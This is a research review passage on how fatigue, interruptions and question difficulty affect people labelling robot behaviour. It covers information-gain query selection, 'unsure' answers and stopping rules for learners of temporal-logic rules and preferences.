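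Over longer periods, people can get faster without getting worse. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied online workers who gave yes-or-no verdicts on questions and answers about images. Among those who completed at least 100 batches of 50 verdicts, the time per verdict fell from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds, while their agreement with the majority rose from 88.1% to 89.0%. But these workers could stop whenever they felt tired, and those who disliked the work had probably left before their hundredth batch.

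Speed and quality can also change at different times. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who each labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

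Two of the students also gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, which may be a sign of inattention. Long runs would not be a useful sign in a session of 16 labels, because if "accept" and "reject" are equally likely each time, 37% of attentive people will give the same answer at least five times in a row.

### Thirty minutes of comparisons

Shankar and colleagues worked with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as spinal cord injury, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Their average age was 45. They averaged 48.1 out of 91 on a scale of physical independence and 33.9 out of 35 on the matching cognitive scale, so their impairments were mostly physical. Each person watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and gave their preferences in three ways, in a varied order.

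| Method | What the person did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose levels for the robot's settings in seven parts of the task | 4 min 10 s |
| Open comments | Watched the task in phases and commented by speech or text | 6 min 16 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Chose between two configurations at a time | Stopped at 30 min |

Covering every pair of the 18 configurations would have taken 153 comparisons, but people completed about 41 within the 30-minute limit. At that rate of 44 seconds per comparison, all 153 would have taken 1 hour 52 minutes. White and colleagues' volunteers needed only 6.9 seconds per preference, but their clips lasted one or two seconds.

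People reported less workload for open comments than for comparisons on all six NASA-TLX scales. They also reported less mental and physical demand for comments than for the questionnaire, although comments took two minutes longer. Shankar and colleagues plot these scores but do not list the values.

The gap between comments and comparisons is weak evidence of how hard a single comparison is, because the comparisons lasted nearly five times as long. People might have found 6 minutes of comparing tolerable. The researchers argue that even a program that picks its comparisons carefully would be too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they didn't test such a program.

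One participant did the comparisons immediately before the open comments and was still exhausted from them. This person's ratings raised average effort and frustration for the comments from below the questionnaire's averages to slightly above them. A single case can't show how common this carry-over is, but carry-over is a problem for any experiment that tests several kinds of question in one sitting. Varying the order spreads the effect across the methods without removing it, and with ten people, one bad sequence can change how the methods rank.

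### Questions during another task

In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) measured how questions add to workload when people are busy. They were designing a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves, and the robot sometimes needs help with unfamiliar food. Their online study included 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them.

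Each person went through 12 conditions of five and a half minutes. Depending on the condition, they had no other task, an easy one (adding numbers) or a hard one (transcribing a video), and questions arrived either one or two minutes apart. Some questions were multiple choice, such as naming the food in a picture. Others asked the person to draw a box around a piece of food or explain in their own words why the robot had failed to pick something up. After each question, people rated their workload on a shortened NASA-TLX.

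The participants without limitations answered an average of 48 questions each in about an hour and a half. Every condition lasted the same time, so halving the gap between questions roughly doubled the number of questions. The design therefore can't separate the effect of more questions from the effect of shorter gaps.

Banerjee and colleagues combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.4 for mental demand, 0.4 for effort and 0.2 for time pressure. The average was 0.40 for the people with real or simulated limitations and 0.36 for the others, a small but significant difference. The score leaves out frustration, which may be the main burden of an interruption.

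Asking questions after a person has finished a task avoids interrupting them but can make the questions harder to answer. In *EgoAsk*, 18 people tidied household objects while a robot asked about them during the task, asked afterwards, or left all the teaching to the person. The robot asked at most 15 questions per round, close to the number of labels a logic learner needs. Overall workload was almost the same in all three conditions (3.09, 3.01 and 3.13 out of 7). When the questions came afterwards, people reported a greater need to reconstruct what they had been doing, while some said questions during the task interrupted them. Eleven of the 18 liked being asked during the task best, and others preferred to finish first.

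Context helps less with accept-or-reject questions, because the trace comes with the question. A person can judge a complete trace just as well after dinner as during dinner. Waiting to ask makes less sense when the question is whether something the robot has just done was acceptable.

People may tolerate interruptions without liking them. Participants in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) found a questioning robot helpful and only slightly distracting, but not very comfortable to work with. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) uses objective measures, including how many requests people ignore and how long they take to start helping after the robot asks. Both measures could show that a household robot is asking at bad times.

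A robot can also let the person decide when to answer. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz compared a robot that asked a question every turn, one that asked only under certain conditions, and one that asked only when invited. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* reports that constant questions made the interaction undesirable, and that the researchers proposed letting the teacher trigger the questions.

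### Predicting the burden of one more question

Banerjee and colleagues used their ratings to build a model that a robot can consult before it asks. It divides time into steps of 10 seconds and predicts workload at step t as

WL(t) = γ·WL(0) + w₀·q(t) + w₁·q(t−1) + … + c.

WL(0) is the person's workload at the start. Each q describes the question asked at that step, if any, by its difficulty, the type of answer and the competing task. The weights γ, w₀, w₁ and so on, and the constant c, come from fitting the model to the ratings. The robot predicts the burden of asking now by running the model with an easy multiple-choice question at the current step.

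The robot then compares this burden with the risk of acting alone. Suppose it estimates that its best way of picking up a piece of banana works 70% of the time, give or take 20 points, and its second-best 60%, give or take 25. In the worst case, the first works only 50% of the time and the second 85%, a gap of 0.35. The robot asks a question when this gap is larger than the predicted workload multiplied by a factor that the designer chooses. If the predicted workload is 0.4, a factor of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.2, so the robot asks, while a factor of 1 gives a threshold of 0.4, so it acts alone.

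There was little evidence that burden builds up from one question to the next. A model that used only the current question had an average squared error of about 0.057 for people without limitations. Models that included up to five minutes of history did no better. Any build-up over the whole session could be hidden in the starting workload, which the model takes as given for each condition. The predictions were also rough, since that squared error means a typical miss of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

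For their simulations, Banerjee and colleagues forced the weights to be positive, so a question could never lower the predicted workload. The rise in workload in those simulations is therefore partly a result of this assumption. With a model fitted to people without limitations, the simulated robot asked about 87% of the food items. With one fitted to people with real or simulated limitations, it asked about 33%, and its average task score fell from 0.67 to 0.34. A difference of 0.04 in reported workload seems too small to account for these drops, so the constraints and tuning probably explain much of them.

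They also tested a real robot with 19 people, including one with multiple sclerosis. The selective robot mostly asked about banana, which it found hard to pick up, and handled carrot and cantaloupe without help. Its success was 26% higher than a robot that never asked, and it raised workload 47% less than one that always asked. The participant with multiple sclerosis reported low workload with every version, possibly because they often ask for help in daily life.

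For that participant, the robot used a model with no memory of earlier questions, so it predicted the same burden for the tenth question as for the first. For everyone else, the model covered only the previous 50 seconds. The experiment supports asking only when the answer is likely to help, but it doesn't show that a robot can predict when someone is getting tired.

### Accuracy from the first case to the last

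The closest evidence on short labelling sessions comes from radiology, where readers decide whether each image shows an abnormality. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six studies, combining two of them. Between 41% and 76% of the images were abnormal. That is closer to a learner's questions than ordinary screening is, because a good question is about equally likely to get a yes or a no. Readers got 9% to 23% faster during a session in every study with usable times.

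| Images in one session | Change in abnormal images caught | Change in normal images passed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15 points | +8 points |
| 50 mammograms | −7 points (not significant) | +7 points (not significant) |
| 60 bone x-rays | −1 point (not significant) | +27 points |
| 100 chest x-rays | −8 points | +5 points (not significant) |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 points | Increase |

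Readers improved during the shortest sessions but became less likely to report a fault during the longest ones. The CT scans also scrolled at a fixed speed, so readers couldn't slow down for a difficult one. Someone watching a live robot or an animation without controls can't slow it down either. But the studies differed in many other ways, and only eight people read the sets of 27.

Readers kept up their performance for longer in a much larger study of real screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) tracked 360 experts as they read the mammograms of more than a million women. Over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, the average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds, and the share of women called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. The share of cancers caught did not change. The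 researchers suggest that the experts searched for less time and needed stronger evidence to report a problem.

If something similar happens with traces, a user would accept them more readily as the session goes on. The user would mistakenly reject fewer harmless traces but miss more subtle breaches. The comparison is loose, because only about 1% of the women had cancer, and experts who read thousands of cases a year have little left to learn about the task.

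Experiments on preferences also give some reassurance. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, which gave shoppers 22 choices about beef, cites a review of five datasets that found no fatigue effects.

People may also change their minds as they go. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns, and their dislike of losing whole weekends grew stronger. This could reflect fatigue, a change of strategy or a clearer idea of what they wanted, but the study doesn't show which. A robot's user could decide halfway through that two pickups in a row are unacceptable, after accepting them earlier. The earlier label would then be wrong even though the person was fully alert when they gave it.

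### Breaks and separate days

Short breaks make people feel better, but they don't reliably improve performance. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples with 2,335 people. Brief pauses between tasks slightly increased vigour and reduced fatigue, each by about a third of a standard deviation, but didn't significantly improve performance overall. Reducing the user's fatigue is reason enough for a robot to offer a break.

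A break can also change how strictly someone judges. After a pause of at least 20 minutes, the screening experts again called back more women, and after a night away they called back even more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts choose when to stop. They also describe a study of airport baggage screeners in which one group worked for 20 minutes and the other worked for up to an hour, taking breaks when they wanted. The two groups detected simulated threats equally well, and screeners felt more engaged when they could choose.

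Spreading the questions over several days would reduce tiredness, but people don't always give the same answer later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and favoured the same response 68% of the time. The study had no same-day repeat, so it is unclear how much of the inconsistency came from the delay. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether examples of a writing habit were annoying. One of them labelled 5.6% of one group of examples "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch labelled on a different day, with no drift within either batch.

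People's standards are less likely to shift between days when they are applying a precise rule than when they are judging by taste. Still, a learner that treats every label as final would mistake such a shift for new information about the rule. The learner could check for shifts by repeating two or three of the first day's traces at the start of the second day, which would take about a minute.

### Sessions of 10 to 30 labels

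None of these measurements of fatigue or practice comes from temporal-logic queries. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah's participants answered only three questions each, too few to show a trend.

At 25 seconds each, 10 to 30 labels take between 4 and 13 minutes. This is probably too short to seriously tire most people, and may even be too short for them to settle into the task. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) treats the first 25 labels as a phase when people are still speeding up, so a typical session of 16 labels would end within it. The first few labels are then the riskiest, and a learner that permanently deletes candidates can't undo their effects. Two practice traces that don't count would add less than a minute.

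Longer sessions are more of a concern. The 60-label final check brings the total to 76 labels and 32 minutes. That is in the range where radiologists' judgements shifted and slightly over the limit Shankar and colleagues set to prevent extreme fatigue. Sixteen full performances by the table-setting robot would take 35 minutes, though the person would mostly be waiting and might be more bored than tired.

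Even mild fatigue could matter when every label has to be right. If the chance of a mistake rises steadily from 2% on the first label to 8% on the sixteenth, the chance that all sixteen are correct is 44%, compared with 72% if the error rate stays at 2%. Learners that allow for mistakes may also handle fatigue poorly. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing questions, notes that it assumes independent answers, as much of the literature does, and that fatigue may break this assumption.

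Measuring fatigue in such a session would take care, because the questions change as it goes on. Roy and Huang's learner moves from small formulas to larger ones, so its later traces may be harder to judge. *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions* found that people spend longer on harder choices, with no overall trend in time per question. Slow or wrong answers near the end could therefore come from harder traces, fatigue or both. An experimenter could separate the two by giving everyone the same few traces at different points in the session and comparing the answers.

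## Choosing questions that people can answer

A simulated teacher labels every trace correctly, however awkward the trace is, so a learner tested only on simulated teachers can choose questions solely by how well they separate the candidates. A person may answer some of those questions almost at random. Research on choosing questions that people can answer is about robots that learn numerical scores from preferences, and most of it would need to be adapted to accept-or-reject labels.

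### Why a useful question can be hard to answer

Suppose the learner is deciding between the pickup-and-delivery rule and a stricter one that requires the delivery at the very next step. The shortest trace that separates them is *pickup*, one idle step, then *deliver*. In an animation, the person may not notice a pause of one step, or may mistake it for the robot's normal delay. A trace with four idle steps separates the same two rules, takes three seconds longer at one step per second, and makes the pause hard to miss. But if the pause lasted a minute, the person might reject the trace for being slow, even though their rule sets no time limit.

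For some pairs of rules, no clearer trace can tell them apart. For example, G(pickup → F deliver) and G(pickup → F X deliver) disagree only on traces where an odd event occurs, in which a pickup and a delivery happen at the same step and no delivery follows.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem for a robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate. If the speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the person can halve the range by choosing between 4.9 and 5.1, but those two speeds look the same. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports this problem with real users. Its learner kept several estimates of what the person wanted, and people often could not tell apart the pairs on which those estimates disagreed most. The researchers added a "skip" option and mixed in more random pairs.

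*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people can't choose between two robot behaviours. Five people watched 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and picked the one whose body height and tilt were closer to a reference video, or answered "can't decide". When the two were almost equally close to the reference, people answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When one was much closer, they always picked it. Two videos can look very different and still be hard to choose between, for instance if one robot stands too high and the other too low.

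### Uncertain answers and informative answers

Bıyık and colleagues compare two ways of scoring a question. **Volume removal** gives the highest score to the question whose answer the robot finds hardest to predict. If the possible answers are A and B, the score is

1 − P(A)² − P(B)²,

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both are equally likely. The name comes from the aim of removing as much as possible of the space of goals the person might have.

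**Information gain** also starts from the uncertainty of the answer, but subtracts the part that would remain if the robot already knew the person's goal:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the goal).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The second term is large for questions that would make the person hesitate or guess, so subtracting it penalises those questions.

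Suppose a mail robot's user wants either the fastest route or the one that stays furthest from people, and the robot assigns equal probability to each. The robot could show the user two nearly identical routes, but the user would pick between them at random. It could instead show a short route through a crowded lobby and a long detour around it. The user would then pick the route that fits their preference 95% of the time, whichever preference they have.

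| | Nearly identical routes | Lobby or detour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the first route, if the user wants speed | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of picking the first route, if the user wants distance | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of picking the first route overall | 50% | 50% |
| Volume removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy once the goal is known | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
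| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal always gives the top score to a question comparing two identical trajectories, although the answer can't teach the robot anything. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to settle on a more useful pair.

If the teacher never makes a mistake, the second term of the gain is zero and both methods choose the same two-answer questions, so tests with an error-free teacher can't reveal the difference. The table-setting robot described earlier follows the same logic as volume removal, because it asks about the ending whose chance of being acceptable is closest to even.

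The 2019 paper claimed that choosing questions one at a time by information gain produces a series close to the best possible one. Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, says this is not guaranteed, because the required mathematical property fails when each question depends on earlier answers.

### Ease ratings for the two methods

Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks. Fifteen people judged a simulated car on a motorway and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets. Twelve people judged a real single-armed Fetch robot as it reached for a target past an obstacle. For each task, participants answered 30 preference queries, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. They had to pick one of the two movements and could not call them equal.

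After each question, participants rated how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the two movements apart. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier than the volume-removal questions on all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, but not on the Fetch robot, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that participants couldn't tell apart.

After the driving and tossing tasks, participants compared two movements, each based on their answers to a different set of questions. On both tasks, they significantly preferred the movement based on their answers to the information gain questions (p < 0.05). The researchers left out this test for the Fetch robot because computing the movements would have taken too long.

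The comparison with volume removal is good evidence that volume removal produces hard questions, but weaker evidence that information gain produces unusually easy ones. Volume removal is a weak baseline because its ideal question is two copies of the same movement. In the paper's simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, and the study with people didn't include random questions. Random pairs are probably easy to compare because they tend to differ a lot, but many of them would give the robot little information.

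### Changing the scene

A robot can also make its questions clearer by changing the scene where the behaviour takes place. If the fastest route to a customer is paved all the way, no pair of routes will show whether the customer minds the robot crossing grass. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot use a hypothetical scene instead, such as one where part of the fastest route is grass.

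CRED starts from guesses about how much the person cares about each feature, such as distance or type of ground. It picks several guesses that differ widely and plans the best route for each. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of routes and keeps the pair with the highest gain. An outer search repeats this in different scenes, using the results so far to decide which scene to try next. Each route in the final question is the best one for some plausible preference, so both should look sensible and differ in a way that matters.

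In the user study, 25 people answered six preference queries per task. One task was carrying coffee across a table without passing over electronics, and the other was delivering food without crossing asphalt roads. The researchers assigned these preferences so they could check what the robot learned. They drew the movements as arrows on a picture of the scene to avoid the wait for an animation.

CRED was compared with two other methods. One used information gain to choose pairs of random movements in random scenes. The other planned routes in one fixed scene from a single best guess about the person's preferences, with some random variation.

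| Median | CRED | Random movements and scenes | Single best guess, fixed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the assigned preference, table (1 is perfect) | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Match with the assigned preference, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED did significantly better in every comparison except the one with random movements on the table task, where the difference in accuracy was not significant. The workload scores are evidently not on the usual scale of 0 to 100, so they can't be compared with those from other studies.

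The method with random movements also used information gain, but people gave it the lowest ease rating. Its movements did not have to reach the goal, and Tung and colleagues report that people found them harder to interpret. The usual formula assumes that the chance of a wrong answer depends only on how much better one movement is than the other, so it doesn't account for strange movements, which can be hard to judge even when they are clearly worse.

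LtlTalk already generates a new scene for each question about temporal logic formulas, but it does this to distinguish between the formulas, not specifically to help people see the difference. Users who have only their own home in mind may not know what they would want in a new, imagined one.

### Giving each trace its own error rate and cost

The same approach could work for membership labels, but none of these studies tested it on people answering temporal-logic queries. The closest work on rules, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024), presents a method that learns a passenger's preferences while keeping the car within traffic rules, and is intended to reduce the number of questions. The calculations that follow go beyond these studies and use assumed error rates.

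Let *p* be the probability, according to the learner, that a trace satisfies the intended rule. Let *e* be the chance that this person mislabels this trace. The chance of an "accept" is then

a = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

and the information gain is H(a) − H(e).

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the gain. It can reflect the time an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. This penalty can differ from one trace to the next, unlike the fixed burdens in the label-and-preference method described earlier. The designer has to decide how many bits to subtract for each second of the person's time. The table uses 0.004 bits per second, so the penalty for 25 seconds is 0.1 bits.

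| Trace | Chance it is acceptable | Error rate | Time | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of one step | 50% | 30% | 20 s | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Pause of four steps | 50% | 5% | 23 s | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Clear trace, probably acceptable | 80% | 2% | 20 s | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Trace the learner is almost sure about | 98% | 5% | 20 s | 0.07 | −0.01 |

If the teacher never made mistakes, asking about the one-step pause would give the learner more information than asking about the clear trace in the third row, because the pause splits the candidates evenly. With this person, asking about the clear trace gives five times as much information as asking about the pause.

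The cost could also be higher for traces with more than one doubtful event, since a rejection wouldn't show which one was wrong. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues tried a similar cost that favoured pairs of movements that differed mainly in one feature.

These calculations require a learner that keeps probabilities. Roy and Huang's learner keeps only a list of candidate formulas, but it could apply the same idea more simply by showing the clearest trace that separates two formulas instead of the shortest. Whichever such trace it shows, the answer eliminates one of the two, so the learner would still be certain to find the rule if every answer is correct.

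The learner could also compare its hypothesis with very different rivals first. Two formulas that disagree on many traces give it more traces to choose from, so it is more likely to find one that is easy to judge. With the three-rival stopping rule on free traces, the learner found the true rule in all 100 of Roy and Huang's runs when it started with the most different rivals, but in only 64 when it started with the closest. Under the exhaustive rule, the order of rivals barely changes the number of labels, and the learner still has to deal with the close ones, so some hard questions would remain for the end of the session.

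### Estimating the error rates

The error rates are the weakest part of this proposal. DAPPER trains on people's "can't decide" answers to predict which pairs they can tell apart. Its simulations allowed up to 2,000 questions, but a session of 16 labels would give far too little data about one person. A designer would have to pool answers from many people or start with rough estimates. Traces with a missing event, a repeated event or two events at the same step would get higher error rates, because these caused trouble in the displays and surveys described earlier.

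Poor estimates of people's error rates could lead the learner to choose worse questions. If it assumes a 5% error rate for a trace that people get wrong 30% of the time, it will ask about that trace too readily. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person, and they suggest, as future work, learning a separate model for each user.

### Letting people answer "unsure"

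Roy and Huang's learner accepts "unsure" only in reply to verbal questions, so someone who can't judge a trace has to guess.

The DAPPER results give an idea of how much information is lost when people have to guess. For the most similar pairs, people couldn't decide about 60% of the time, and when they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time. Suppose they were right exactly 80% of the time when they could decide and had to guess at random the rest of the time. They would be right 62% of the time overall (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5), and each answer would give 0.04 bits of information. If they could say "can't decide" and the learner ignored those answers, the average would be 0.11 bits per question, more than twice as much.

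Theory also favours "don't know" over a wrong answer. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) distinguishes a teacher who leaves some questions unanswered from one who answers them incorrectly. If a learner can identify something exactly by asking the teacher who gives wrong answers a reasonable number of questions, it can also do so with the teacher who leaves questions unanswered. L*LM (2024) learns automata from examples and a written description, and its results clearly improved when the teacher could answer "unsure". That teacher was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use the option.

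A learner of temporal logic would need a plan for "unsure" answers. Such an answer eliminates no candidate formulas, so Roy and Huang's learner would choose the same trace again unless it recorded which traces it had already shown. It could try a different trace that separates the same two formulas. If the person is unsure about several such traces, they may not have decided what they want, and the learner could provisionally adopt the stricter formula. The robot would then avoid the doubtful behaviour, perhaps unnecessarily.

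People may also know how two doubtful cases relate. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) lets a teacher who can't label a sequence say that if one sequence is acceptable, another must be too. A user might be unsure whether two pickups in a row are acceptable but know that if three are, two are as well. The learner could then eliminate every candidate that accepts three and rejects two.

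An answer of "about equal" to a preference query is useful evidence. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a threshold for the smallest difference a person notices. With the threshold they used, a simulated person answers "about equal" 46% of the time when two movements have the same score, and 22% of the time when the scores differ by two units. In their simulations, using these answers instead of discarding them improved learning on three of four tasks and made little difference on the fourth.

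An "unsure" label is harder to interpret, because the person may not have seen the trace clearly or may not have made up their mind. Two buttons, "show me again" and "I haven't decided", would show whether the learner should change the display or the question.

### When to stop asking

Assigning a penalty to each question also lets the learner decide when to stop. Under Bıyık and colleagues' rule, the robot stops when every remaining question has a penalty greater than its expected gain. If only the last trace in the table of labels were left, the learner would stop even though there would still be a 2% chance that the trace is unacceptable. The researchers set the penalty using 100 simulated users and tested it on another 100, and the rule ended the questioning close to the best point.

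Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that stopping is optimal at that point, but it treats the later questions as a fixed list. A real learner can choose each question after seeing the previous answer, which can make continuing worthwhile. Suppose one rule has a probability of 98%, and another 1,024 rules share the remaining 2% equally. With an error-free teacher, the best first question separates the leading rule from all the others and gains 0.14 bits. If each question carries a penalty of 0.15 bits, the learner stops.

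If the learner asked anyway, there would be a 2% chance of a surprising answer, and ten more questions, each yielding one bit, could then identify the true rule. On average, the learner would gain 0.34 bits for a penalty of 0.18. Temporal logic is especially prone to this problem because so many unlikely formulas can remain on the list. The learner could look several questions ahead before stopping, but this would take more computing time.

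The number of bits an answer provides also doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. Learning whether the robot may enter the storeroom can provide exactly as many bits as learning whether it may carry a hot pan past a child. For a rule about injury, the designer should give much less weight to the person's time, so that the learner keeps asking even when it is almost sure of the answer.
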